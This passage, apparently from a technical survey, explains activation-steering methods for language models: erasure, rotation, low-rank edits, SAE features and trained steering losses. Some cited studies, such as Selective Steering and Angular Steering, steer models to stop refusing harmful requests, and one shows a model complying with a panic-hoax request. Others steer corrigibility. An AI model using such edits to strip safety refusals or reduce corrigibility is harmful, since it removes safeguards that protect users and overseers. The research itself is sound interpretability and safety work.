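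For erasure, the principle is to make the concept unreadable at the lowest cost. An activation is *linearly guarded* against a concept if no linear predictor can guess the concept's presence better than a constant guess. As Gaintseva and colleagues recount, this is equivalent to zero covariance between the activation and the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, it means that the two groups have the same mean. *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced least-squares concept erasure, derives the affine edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change. For a single concept and an invertible covariance matrix, the edit simplifies to

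$$\Phi(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference of means, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all texts together.

If both clouds contain equally many texts, then $\mu = (2, 1)$ and the formula gives $\Phi(h) = (1.2 + 0.8h_2,\; h_2)$. The edit replaces the first number with the value predicted from the second. It therefore keeps the part of the first number that is unrelated to the bridge, while plain removal discards that part. The table compares four ways to equalise the two means.

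| Erasure | Result for (1.5, 0.6) | Average squared change over both clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first axis | (0, 0.6) | 6 |
| Set the first number to its overall mean, 2 | (2, 0.6) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1.68, 0.6) | 1.36 |
| Oracle LEACE, which knows each text's label | (2.5, 0.6) | 1 |

The last row uses a variant from the same paper that requires a label for whether each text has the concept. It shifts all bridge texts by (−1, 0) and all others by (1, 0), so with known labels the smallest edit that erases the concept is again a constant shift for each group. These labels aren't available when a model is in use. Both versions of LEACE keep the edit as small as possible however the dimensions are weighted.

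Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain removal equals LEACE if the activations have mean zero, variance one and no correlations. Real activations don't meet these conditions, and the first row of the table shows how ignoring this can make the results worse.

Making the means equal does not always hide a concept completely. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank texts with the concept above texts without it. This can happen when most texts with the concept score slightly higher, but a few score very low and pull the group's mean down. In the two-cloud example, no trace of the concept remains, because the clouds have the same Gaussian shape and coincide after the edit.

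MidSteer extends the idea from erasing a concept to replacing it with another. Let $c_1$ be the covariance of the activation with the label of the source concept, and $c_2$ the same for the target concept. The method looks for the cheapest affine edit after which the activation varies with the source label as it used to vary with the target label. For one pair of concepts, this works out as

$$\Phi(h) = h + (c_2 - c_1)\,\frac{c_1^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{c_1^\top \Sigma^{-1}c_1}.$$

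The fraction is a linear measure of how strongly the activation expresses the source concept, and the edit moves the activation from source towards target in proportion to this fraction. Setting $c_2 = 0$ gives LEACE, and $c_2 = -c_1$ gives a two-way swap that Gaintseva and colleagues call LEACE-Switch.

The difference between a swap and a one-way replacement was clearest in a test on SDXL, an image generator, where the goal was to turn horses into motorcycles. All three methods tested (reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer) did this on prompts for a horse. On prompts for a motorcycle, reflection and LEACE-Switch turned motorcycles into horses, which lowered the score for how well the pictures matched "motorcycle" from 70.7 to 52.9 and 53.3, respectively. With MidSteer, the score stayed at 70.7.

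They also steered the language model Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity towards helpfulness. At the highest strength, MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281. The rating for four unrelated concepts was 8.48 out of 10, compared with 8.46 before steering. Reflection at the same nominal strength left toxicity at 0.380 and cut the rating for unrelated concepts to 3.11. LEACE-Switch did little damage but lowered toxicity only to 0.346.

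The researchers tested five strengths but did not match them across methods. MidSteer makes a complete replacement at strength 1, while the other two methods need strength 2. Plotting success against damage across all strengths reduces this problem, and MidSteer still does better. But the method they call vanilla steering is the reflection, so the experiment doesn't test whether an affine edit beats an added vector.

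### Does keeping the length help?

The argument for rotation is based on how models process activations. Before each attention or feed-forward block, recent models apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root mean square and rescales each number by a learned factor. The block therefore responds to the activation's direction and hardly at all to its length. Vu and Nguyen (2025) conclude in *Angular Steering* that steering should change only the direction. Lengths also grow from layer to layer, so an $\alpha$ that suits one layer can be far too large or too small at another, while rotating by a given angle changes the direction by the same amount at any layer.

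Their method works in one fixed plane with perpendicular unit vectors $b_1$, the concept direction, and $b_2$, which they derive from how that direction varies between layers. It leaves everything outside the plane alone and turns the part inside the plane, $h_P$, to a chosen angle $\theta$:

$$\Phi(h) = h - h_P + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2).$$

In one example, Vu and Nguyen asked Qwen2.5-7B to create a hoax website that spreads panic. The model refused at a steering angle of 20°, complied at 200° and offered an educational alternative at 300°. They argue that, if the activation's length is held fixed, adding a vector is a rotation by less than 180° and removing a direction is a rotation to 90°. This is true in the plane that contains both the activation and the concept direction, but that plane differs for each activation. Angular Steering uses the same plane for all activations,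 so the older edits are not strictly special cases of it.

You and colleagues report clear gains over addition. They tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, averaging three multiple-choice scores and rating open answers for being both true and informative:

| Model and method | Multiple choice, % | Open answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added difference of means | 40.5 | 49.7 |
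| Llama-3.1-8B, Spherical Steering | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, added difference of means | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Spherical Steering | 51.6 | 77.8 |

They tuned each method separately, which is fair for comparing finished methods but does not equalise steering strength. Spherical Steering also has a gate that sets $t$ for each token and skips tokens whose activations already point the right way, so the gains may come from the gate, the rotation or both. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which reuses this gated rotation for another purpose, warns that some of its own results also mix the effects of the two.

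In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) rotate activations only at layers where harmful and harmless prompts have average components of opposite sign along the concept direction. They steered eight models to stop refusing harmful requests and counted how often the models gave harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate was 74.0% for Selective Steering, 13.5% for standard Angular Steering and 39.4% for adaptive Angular Steering, which rotates only activations that already point towards the concept. On Llama-3.1-8B, the selective and adaptive methods both reached 77.9%, and the standard method reached 74.0%. The methods differed more in their side effects. Qwen2.5-3B kept its 88% accuracy on school mathematics under Selective Steering but dropped to 0% under standard Angular Steering. Each method ran at the angle that gave it the most harmful answers, so these comparisons don't match steering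 strength either.

Dang and Ngo attribute much of the advantage to length, and claim to prove that Angular Steering's formula doesn't preserve length. Their proof shows only that the formula can change an activation at $\theta = 0$, but a vector can change without changing length. For example, if the plane is the whole two-dimensional space, the formula turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which has the same length. The formula always replaces $h_P$ with another vector of length $\|h_P\|$ in the same plane, so the activation's total length stays the same.

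An experiment meant to isolate the effect of length has a related flaw. With the same layers and the same value of $\theta$, their formula reached 74.0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Angular Steering's reached 2.9%. But $\theta$ is the angle the activation turns through in one formula and the angle it ends up at in the other, so equal values produce different edits.

The paper does not provide a useful comparison of rotation with addition, because it doesn't report the strength of the added vector and it lists identical control scores for addition and standard Angular Steering on all eight models. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) compares a rotation with a matched additive update within an adaptive safety method, and finds that the rotation defends better against harmful prompts.

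Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, ran the most careful test. They used the same difference-of-means direction throughout and matched methods by the angle between the edited activation and that direction. In the two-cloud example, the shift took $h$ to (3.5, 0.6), which is 9.7° from the first axis. A rotation to the same angle gives (1.59, 0.27). The two results differ only in length.

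The experiment covered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The researchers edited the activation of every token at one layer, three-quarters of the way through the model. Probes also confirmed part of the case for rotation. Those given only an activation's direction detected the concepts about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

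Rotation keeps an activation's length fixed, but at large angles it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, much more than addition to the same angle did. It also lowered accuracy on knowledge questions more. Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated activations and lengthened them by a chosen factor. At their largest angle, where the cosine with the concept direction is 0.7, lengthening by a factor of 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steering task varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points across all the factors they tried.

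They hypothesize that a vector of fixed length can hold only limited information, so a strong concept displaces the rest. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks everything else in it to 71%. Lengthening the result by a factor of 1.2 brings this back up to 86%. Reaching the same cosine by addition leaves everything else intact but makes the vector 40% longer.

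However, when the researchers added a fixed vector with the same strength for every token, restoring the original length made little difference. That comparison, too, changes only length. So length seems to matter mainly when a method forces every token to the same angle, and nobody has explained why. The study used one layer per model and a single random seed. Its results give little support to the idea that rotation works because it preserves length, though pure rotation scored highest on the steering tasks themselves.

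### Low-rank edits and weight updates

LoReFT chooses a small number $r$ of directions and rewrites the activation only along them:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of the $r \times d$ matrix $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors, where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. $Rh$ gives the activation's current components along these vectors, and $Wh + b$ gives their replacements. Because $W$ multiplies the whole activation, the new bridge component can depend on anything the activation encodes linearly, such as whether the text is a recipe. The edit leaves components perpendicular to the rows of $R$ unchanged.

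This class consists of exactly those affine edits whose changes stay within $r$ dimensions. It includes most of the edits above as special cases:

| Edit | The same edit in LoReFT's form |
|---|---|
| Add $\alpha s$ | $r = 1$, $R = W = s^\top$, $b = \alpha$ |
| Remove $s$ | $r = 1$, $R = s^\top$, $W = 0$, $b = 0$ |
| LEACE on the two clouds | $r = 1$, $R = (1, 0)$, $W = (0, 0.8)$, $b = 1.2$ |
| MidSteer with one pair of concepts | $r = 1$, with $R$ along $c_2 - c_1$ |
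| Turn by a fixed angle in a fixed plane (Selective Steering) | $r = 2$, with $W$ equal to the rotated $R$ |
| Linear-AcT | Usually needs $r = d$, because it rescales every number |
| Turn to a chosen angle (Angular Steering), or part of the way to a direction (Spherical Steering) | Impossible, because these edits are not affine |

The best edit in a larger class is at least as good as the best edit in a smaller class within it, but training may not find it. On Gemma-2-2B, a steering vector has 2,304 parameters and a LoReFT edit with $r = 4$ has 18,436. The extra parameters can also fit incidental features of the training examples, such as a phrase overused by the model that wrote them.

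LoRA changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has rank at most $r$. For an input $x$, the layer's output changes by $BAx$. The formula resembles LoReFT's, but here $x$ is the input to the matrix being changed. For the last matrix in a feed-forward block, that input has already passed through the block's non-linear function, so the change can depend on the residual stream in ways that no affine edit of the stream can copy. LoRA can also alter the matrices that determine which earlier tokens each token attends to.

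Some affine edits are LoRA updates, but neither class contains the other. Removing the direction $s$ from one layer's output is a rank-one LoRA update if the layer has no bias, since $(I - ss^\top)W_0 = W_0 - s(s^\top W_0)$. Gaintseva and colleagues note that merging an affine edit into the weights adds no computation at inference. But the merged edit removes $s$ only from that layer's output, not from what earlier layers have already added to the residual stream. LoRA's update $BAx$ has no constant term, so adding the same vector for every possible input requires a bias, which standard LoRA does not train.

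### How a prompt differs

A prompt applies no formula to the activations of the user's question or of the answer. It adds tokens that the others can attend to. In one attention head, the output for token $i$ is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens up to that point, with weights that sum to 1. Call this average $o_i$ without the prompt. If token $i$ now gives a share $\lambda_i$ of its attention to the prompt, and $p_i$ is the average over the prompt's tokens alone, the output becomes

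$$o_i' = (1 - \lambda_i)\,o_i + \lambda_i\,p_i = o_i + \lambda_i\,(p_i - o_i).$$

This is exact in the first layer if the other tokens keep their positions. In higher layers, the prompt has already changed the vectors that go into $o_i$, so the effects compound.

The last expression also adds a vector with some strength, but both the vector and its strength vary by token, head and layer. In a bread recipe, the model may attend strongly to an instruction about the bridge while choosing a comparison for the crust and ignore it while writing the oven temperature, whereas a fixed vector is added with the same strength at both points.

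Prompts are also limited in how they can change an activation. Since $\lambda_i$ cannot exceed 1, a head can move only part or all of the way towards the output it would compute from the prompt's tokens alone, and those tokens must come from text. Adding a vector has no such bound and can create activations that no text would cause. It can therefore force a concept on a model that ignores instructions, but Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a constant shift can also take a model outside the range of activations it learned to handle.

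## Which direction works best without training on outputs?

When two groups of activations have the same shape, adding the right fixed vector is the best way to turn one into the other. The methods that take the least compute find this vector from activations or a pretrained dictionary of features alone, without using what the model writes when steered. On AxBench, the difference of means did best of the five such methods, ahead of SAE features, LAT, PCA and the linear probe, but all five scored far below prompting. All five add a fixed vector, so their scores differ because of the direction each one uses and how well the tested strengths suited it.

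### What each recipe optimises

The difference of means, $\delta$, needs only a subtraction. PCA searches for the unit vector along which activations vary most,

$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\; w^\top C\,w,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Labels play no part in this objective, so PCA finds the Golden Gate Bridge only if the bridge is the largest source of variation. Wu and colleagues report that including texts without the concept made no significant difference. The random differences that LAT uses have twice the covariance of the activations themselves, so without the rescaling to length one, LAT would return the same direction as PCA on all the texts.

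A linear probe minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability that the classifier assigns to the correct labels:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(y_i\,(w\cdot h_i + b)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a token from a bridge text and −1 for any other token, $b$ is an intercept, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability.

An SAE's encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list $z$ of feature values, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$, a weighted sum of feature directions. Training minimises

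$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0,$$

where $\|z\|_0$ counts the non-zero values and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. This favours patterns that are common in the training text, so a rare concept may not get a feature of its own.

### Three directions for the two clouds

The two clouds are centred at (1, 1) without the bridge and (3, 1) with it, so the difference of means is $\delta = (2, 0)$. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. With plenty of data, the probe converges to the difference of means corrected for the covariance, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (5.56, -4.44)$, which points along (0.78, −0.62).

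Pooling the two clouds raises the variance of the first number from 1 to 2, because their centres lie 1 on either side of the overall mean. PCA on the pooled clouds then gives (0.87, 0.48) as the leading direction. PCA on the bridge texts alone gives (0.71, 0.71), the long axis of their slanted cloud, regardless of where the other cloud lies. The two clouds don't determine an SAE feature, because an SAE is trained on text on every subject.

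The table shows how well each direction detects the bridge. It also shows where the average activation without the bridge, (1, 1), ends up if we push it along that direction until its first number is 3. When the activation for a bridge text has a first number of 3, its second number averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Result of the push | Second number's distance from 1, in standard deviations |
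|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.92 | (3, 1) | 0 |
| Classifier, (0.78, −0.62) | 0.99 | (3, −0.6) | 2.7 |
| PCA on both clouds, (0.87, 0.48) | 0.83 | (3, 2.11) | 1.8 |
| PCA on bridge texts, (0.71, 0.71) | 0.77 | (3, 3) | 3.3 |

Like the noise-cancelling detector in the earlier example, the classifier detects best because it uses the second number to cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to the bridge. Using the same weights as a steering vector lowers the second number by 1.6, which results in an activation that bridge texts almost never produce.

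Multiplying the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix undoes the correction and gives a vector along (1, 0) again. SAEs instead learn separate vectors for detection and steering. AxBench uses the encoder's weights to detect a feature and the decoder's direction to steer towards it.

The same mismatch appears when we remove a direction. Removing the classifier's direction from both clouds reduces the distance between their centres from 2 to 1.25, while removing (1, 0) reduces it to zero. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) report a similar result for real models edited at the last layer, where the direction that best separated two groups of prompts was the least effective to remove. They make no claim about adding vectors or about earlier layers.

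AxBench provides the best evidence on adding vectors. The two-cloud explanation covers only part of its result, because the probe steered much worse than the difference of means without detecting concepts any better. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show how the two directions can come to differ. If a probe starts with all its weights at zero and has equally many examples of each kind, its first step of gradient descent goes exactly along the difference of means. Later steps can turn it away from that direction, especially when there are few examples. With thousands of numbers per activation, many different weight vectors can separate a small training set, and the probe's loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to any of them.

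### A theorem in favour of the difference of means

Im and Li also prove that the difference of means is optimal in one specific sense. They start from contrastive pairs with activations $h_+$ and $h_-$, and look for the constant vector $v$ that brings each $h_-$ as close as possible to its partner:

$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2.$$

If $\bar d = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$ is the mean of the differences, the loss splits into two parts:

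$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - \bar d\|^2 + \|v - \bar d\|^2.$$

Only the second part depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v = \bar d$. Im and Li reach the same answer by setting the gradient to zero.

The proof requires the activations to have finite means, and also finite variances if the loss is to be finite. It doesn't require them to be Gaussian or the two groups to have distributions of the same shape. The pairing doesn't affect the answer either, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. Pairs help only by keeping unrelated differences out of the averages.

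The theorem compares only constant vectors, so a more flexible edit may still do better when the positive and negative activations form clouds of different shapes. Squared distance also weights every number in the activation equally, although later layers may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others. Most importantly, the loss doesn't include the model's output, so only an experiment can show whether making negative activations resemble positive ones changes the text.

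Im and Li argue against PCA using an idealised case in which $h_+ = h_- + v^*$ for every pair. The differences are then identical, so they have no variance and no leading component. This argument applies only if PCA subtracts the mean difference first, because without that step the leading direction would be $v^*$ itself.

### Testing the theorem on seven behaviours

Im and Li compared four recipes on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, using seven behaviours that included refusing requests, accepting correction from humans (corrigibility) and seeking wealth. In the main test, the model answered questions with two options, one of which showed the behaviour. They applied every vector to the residual stream at layer 13 and used a validation set to pick a multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3.

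They also asked the questions without answer options and had GPT-4 rate each response out of 10 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. The table shows their results averaged over the seven behaviours.

| Recipe | Probability of the target answer after adding the vector, % | The same after subtracting it, % | Open answers: rating after adding minus rating after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of differences | 71.1 | 22.6 | 1.09 |
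| Linear probe | 56.2 | 33.1 | 1.65 |
| PCA of differences | 53.0 | 41.5 | −0.05 |
| PCA of activations | 53.0 | 44.8 | 0.24 |

On multiple-choice questions, the mean of differences had the largest effect for all seven behaviours, whether the researchers added or subtracted it. On open questions, it had the largest effect for four behaviours and the probe for the other three, but the probe had the higher average. Much of that average comes from corrigibility, where subtracting the probe's vector cut the rating to 0.24, while subtracting the mean of differences left it at 4.76. Im and Li conclude that their theory also holds for open answers, but a four-to-three split is weak support for this.

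The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a vector's direction from that of its strength. The mean of differences kept its natural length, the PCA vectors had length one, and the probe's vector was as long as the standard deviation of the activations along it. Im and Li observed that the probe's vector for corrigibility pointed in much the same direction as the mean of differences but was far shorter. Since no multiplier exceeded 3, short vectors may not have been tested at their best strength. For refusal, PCA of activations gave the target answer a probability of 64.9% when added and 63.7% when subtracted, so it barely affected the model. A wrong direction or too short a vector could explain that. AxBench reduces the problem by rescaling these vectors to length one and tuning the strength for each concept, and the difference of means also ranks first there.

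On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean of differences, a constant vector, lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 53 percentage points for survival instinct. The probe's vector raised it by 1 to 12 points. The theorem covers only moves that start from a negative example, so it gives no guarantee for an activation that already expresses the behaviour.

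### Did AxBench choose the wrong SAE features?

The difference of means beat SAE features on AxBench, but researchers dispute whether that test was fair to SAEs. To steer with an SAE, someone has to match a concept to one feature among thousands. Wu and colleagues relied on Neuronpedia's labels, which describe what a feature responds to, not necessarily what it makes the model write. They also steered the instruction-tuned 2B model with SAEs trained on the base model, because none were available for the instruction-tuned version.

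Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute the poor steering results of SAEs to how features are selected. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make the model produce particular tokens. To tell them apart, they first multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. They treat the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the feature's vocabulary.

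The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also in this vocabulary. For the output score, the researchers run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly. They take the token from the feature's vocabulary that the model now ranks highest, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$ into

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

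where $|V|$ is the number of tokens the model knows. The output score is the rise in $P$ caused by the edit. This takes one forward pass per feature and no examples of the concept.

Two features of Gemma-2-2B illustrate the difference. One at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Turning it up makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up makes the model mention hair in a story while still writing fluent sentences. In a random sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and few scored high on both. This fits AxBench's finding that choosing features by how well they detect a concept didn't improve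 steering.

Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B, with and without a minimum output score:

| SAE features steered | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 20, the reported score nearly tripled, from 0.191 to 0.546. But the rerun scored 0.293 before any selection, so the filter accounts for a factor of 1.9. At layer 31, the filter accounts for a factor of only 1.2, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the rerun. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge caused the difference between the original and rerun scores. Either would also affect other methods, but Arad and colleagues compare their new SAE scores with AxBench's published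 scores for those methods.

Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test, so the filtered SAEs' score of 0.546 is an average over only the remaining concepts. LoRA's 0.602 and ReFT-r1's 0.630 are averages over all 500, including any that are difficult for every method. The paper reports that the filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best competing method's score at layer 20, but that percentage is relative to LoRA. Relative to ReFT-r1, it would be 87%. The output score helps predict which features will steer well, but the experiment doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards a concept whose own feature fails the threshold.

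Later work also finds that the choice of features matters, but questions whether output score is the best basis for choosing them. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, found only a weak link between how interpretable features are and how well they steer, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They selected features by how much turning each one up changes the model's next-token predictions, which improved steering by 52.5% over selection by output score across three models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that none of the selection methods it tested improved steadily as more features were used, because features with little or even harmful effect eventually outweighed the useful ones.

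### Better labels and easier concepts

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They then used each SAE feature as a classifier for each tag, predicting the tag when the feature was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored every pairing of feature and tag by precision and recall, correcting for how common the tag was. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

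Jørgensen and Hansen also changed how steering strength is applied and chosen. AxBench adds a multiple of the feature's direction, whereas they hold the feature at a fixed value, chosen for each pair from 20 options by cross-validation on 20 instructions. AxBench also chose a separate strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing one for each feature as a departure from it. The differences are their finer search, larger number of instructions and type of edit.

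Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". On several forums, their selected features scored about the same as AxBench's published result for LoRA and far above its published result for the difference of means, but below prompting. They tested layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, and neither the layers nor the concepts match those behind the published scores.

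Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, and a one-word topic is easier to work into an answer than "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". But easier concepts can't explain all of it, because the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept rating almost closed, and the selected features steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels. Removing Arad and colleagues' output-score filter made only a modest difference, so in this experiment matching features to clear topics mattered more than the filter.

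### SAE features against mean differences on the same tasks

Neither reply to AxBench reran the difference of means, so it remains unclear whether a well-chosen SAE feature would beat it under equal conditions. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model*, compared the two directly on school mathematics and on formatting instructions. For each task, Xie recorded activations with and without extra text in the prompt (worked examples or the formatting instruction) and used the average difference as one steering vector. To get the SAE vector, Xie listed the most active features at the last prompt token, removed those that were also prominent without the extra text, and chose one of those left.

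In the mathematics tests, Xie made the strength fall as the answer went on:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1+\omega t)^k},$$

where $t$ counts the generated tokens, and $\omega$ and $k$ control how fast the edit fades. With a large constant strength, the SAE feature made the model write "Since Since Since". With the fading strength, it beat the mean difference in seven of eight comparisons across two Gemma-2 models and four sets of problems. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on the GSM8K problems, where the mean difference raised accuracy from 22.3% to 53.4% and the SAE feature raised it to 49.1%.

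These gains may be weak evidence about directions for reasoning. On GSM8K, the SAE feature gave Gemma-2-2B an accuracy of 16.8%, while starting the answer with "Since" without steering gave 16.4%. On the 9B model, the mean difference consistently made answers begin with "First", and supplying that word without steering gave 53.9%. Both vectors seem to work largely by triggering an opening that leads into step-by-step working. Eight worked examples in the prompt did much better than either vector, with 27.2% on the 2B model and 69.6% on the 9B model.

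For formatting tasks, the better direction depended on the format. The mean difference produced valid JSON in 97.6% of answers, compared with 43.9% for the best SAE feature, and was slightly better on lower-case text (95.6% against 92.2%). The best SAE feature did better on upper-case text (81.6% against 65.5%), and the two were about equal at making the model answer in a particular language. Labels were again a poor guide to which feature would work best. Three features with JSON-related labels produced valid JSON in 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of answers, and the best feature for upper-case text had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements.

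## Which training objective gives the best steering?

A trained steering vector has the same form as a difference of means, a fixed direction times a strength, but training sets the direction by its effect on the model's output. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, give an example of why this could matter. They tested a wealth-seeking vector, computed as a difference of mean activations at the letter that answers a multiple-choice question. One question asked whether to keep buried gold secretly or tell the authorities. They added the vector, supplied the answer "(A)", which meant keeping the gold, and let Llama-2-7B continue. It wrote, "I cannot recommend that you claim the wealth without telling anyone." The activation at the letter seems to have captured the choice of an option rather than the behaviour the option describes.

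### What training on the output changes

In each training step, the model reads an instruction and an example response while the current vector $v$ is active at the chosen layer. The model assigns a probability to each token of the response, and the loss turns these probabilities into one number. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each edited activation changed slightly. If $g_p$ is this gradient for the token at position $p$, the gradient for the vector is

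$$\nabla_v L = \alpha \sum_p g_p.$$

The optimiser moves $v$ against this gradient and keeps the model's weights fixed. Each $g_p$ is backpropagated through all the layers above the edit, so a direction that doesn't affect those layers' output gets no gradient, even if it perfectly separates bridge texts from other texts.

Training takes longer than a subtraction, but not much longer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with AxBench, reports training times of 5 to 8 minutes per concept on a data-centre GPU.

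### Three losses on the model's responses

Let $x$ be a request for a bread recipe, $y^c$ a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and $y$ a plain response. Let $p$ and $p_v$ be the original and steered models' probabilities.

The **language-modelling loss** uses only the bridge response:

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\log p_v(y^c \mid x) = -\sum_i \log p_v(y^c_i \mid x,\, y^c_{<i}).$$

The language-modeling objective rewards any change that makes the example responses more probable. If the examples are meant to steer a model toward talking about a bridge, those changes include mentioning the bridge, but also copying the tone and phrasing of the model that wrote the examples.

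**BiPO**, or bi-directional preference optimisation, is Cao and colleagues' method. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a common way to fine-tune models on pairs of better and worse responses. It measures how much steering has raised the bridge response relative to the plain one, compared with the original model:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_v(y^c \mid x)}{p(y^c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_v(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{BiPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

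The constant $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may move from the original, and Wu and colleagues set it to 0.1. In about half of the training steps, chosen at random, BiPO subtracts the vector instead of adding it and treats the plain response as better. BiPO therefore trains one vector to produce the behaviour when added and suppress it when subtracted.

**RePS**, or reference-free preference steering, is Wu and colleagues' own loss. A recipe that discusses a bridge is a very improbable text, so they argue that training shouldn't hold the model close to its original behaviour. For adding a concept, RePS compares average log-likelihoods per token:

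$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y \mid x), \qquad \beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\, 1\big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. "Reference-free" is slightly misleading, because the weight $\beta^+$ comes from the original model. The less probable the bridge response is under the original model, the more heavily RePS weights it.

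Dividing by length prevents long responses from dominating. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) trains a vector on tutoring dialogues using a BiPO-style loss without this division, so longer utterances can contribute larger margins. At its trained strength, the vector pushed the model too strongly to keep writing instead of stopping.

RePS also treats removal differently from addition. Instead of subtracting the vector, its removal step takes out whatever positive component the activation has along it:

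$$\Phi_{\text{null}}(h) = h - \frac{\max(h \cdot v,\, 0)}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

With $v = (2, 0)$, this edit turns (1.5, 0.6) into (0, 0.6) and leaves (−0.5, 0.6) unchanged, because the latter has no positive component along $v$ to remove. Subtracting $v$ would instead push (−0.5, 0.6) to (−2.5, 0.6). A second term, $\Delta^-$, rewards the plain response over the bridge response under the removal edit, and the full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$. LoRA and LoReFT have no single direction to remove, so RePS uses negative strengths for them.

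### One step with numbers

Suppose the bridge response has 100 tokens and the plain response has 80. The table gives invented log-likelihoods and the losses they produce. The last column describes a bad vector that makes both responses less probable.

| | No vector | Current vector | One step later | Bad vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p_v(y^c \mid x)$, bridge | −170 | −120 | −118 | −190 |
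| $\log p_v(y \mid x)$, plain | −50 | −64 | −65 | −110 |
| Language-modelling loss | 170 | 120 | 118 | 190 |
| BiPO loss | 0.693 | 0.0017 | 0.0012 | 0.018 |
| RePS loss, adding term only | 203.4 | 143.2 | 140.8 | 226.6 |

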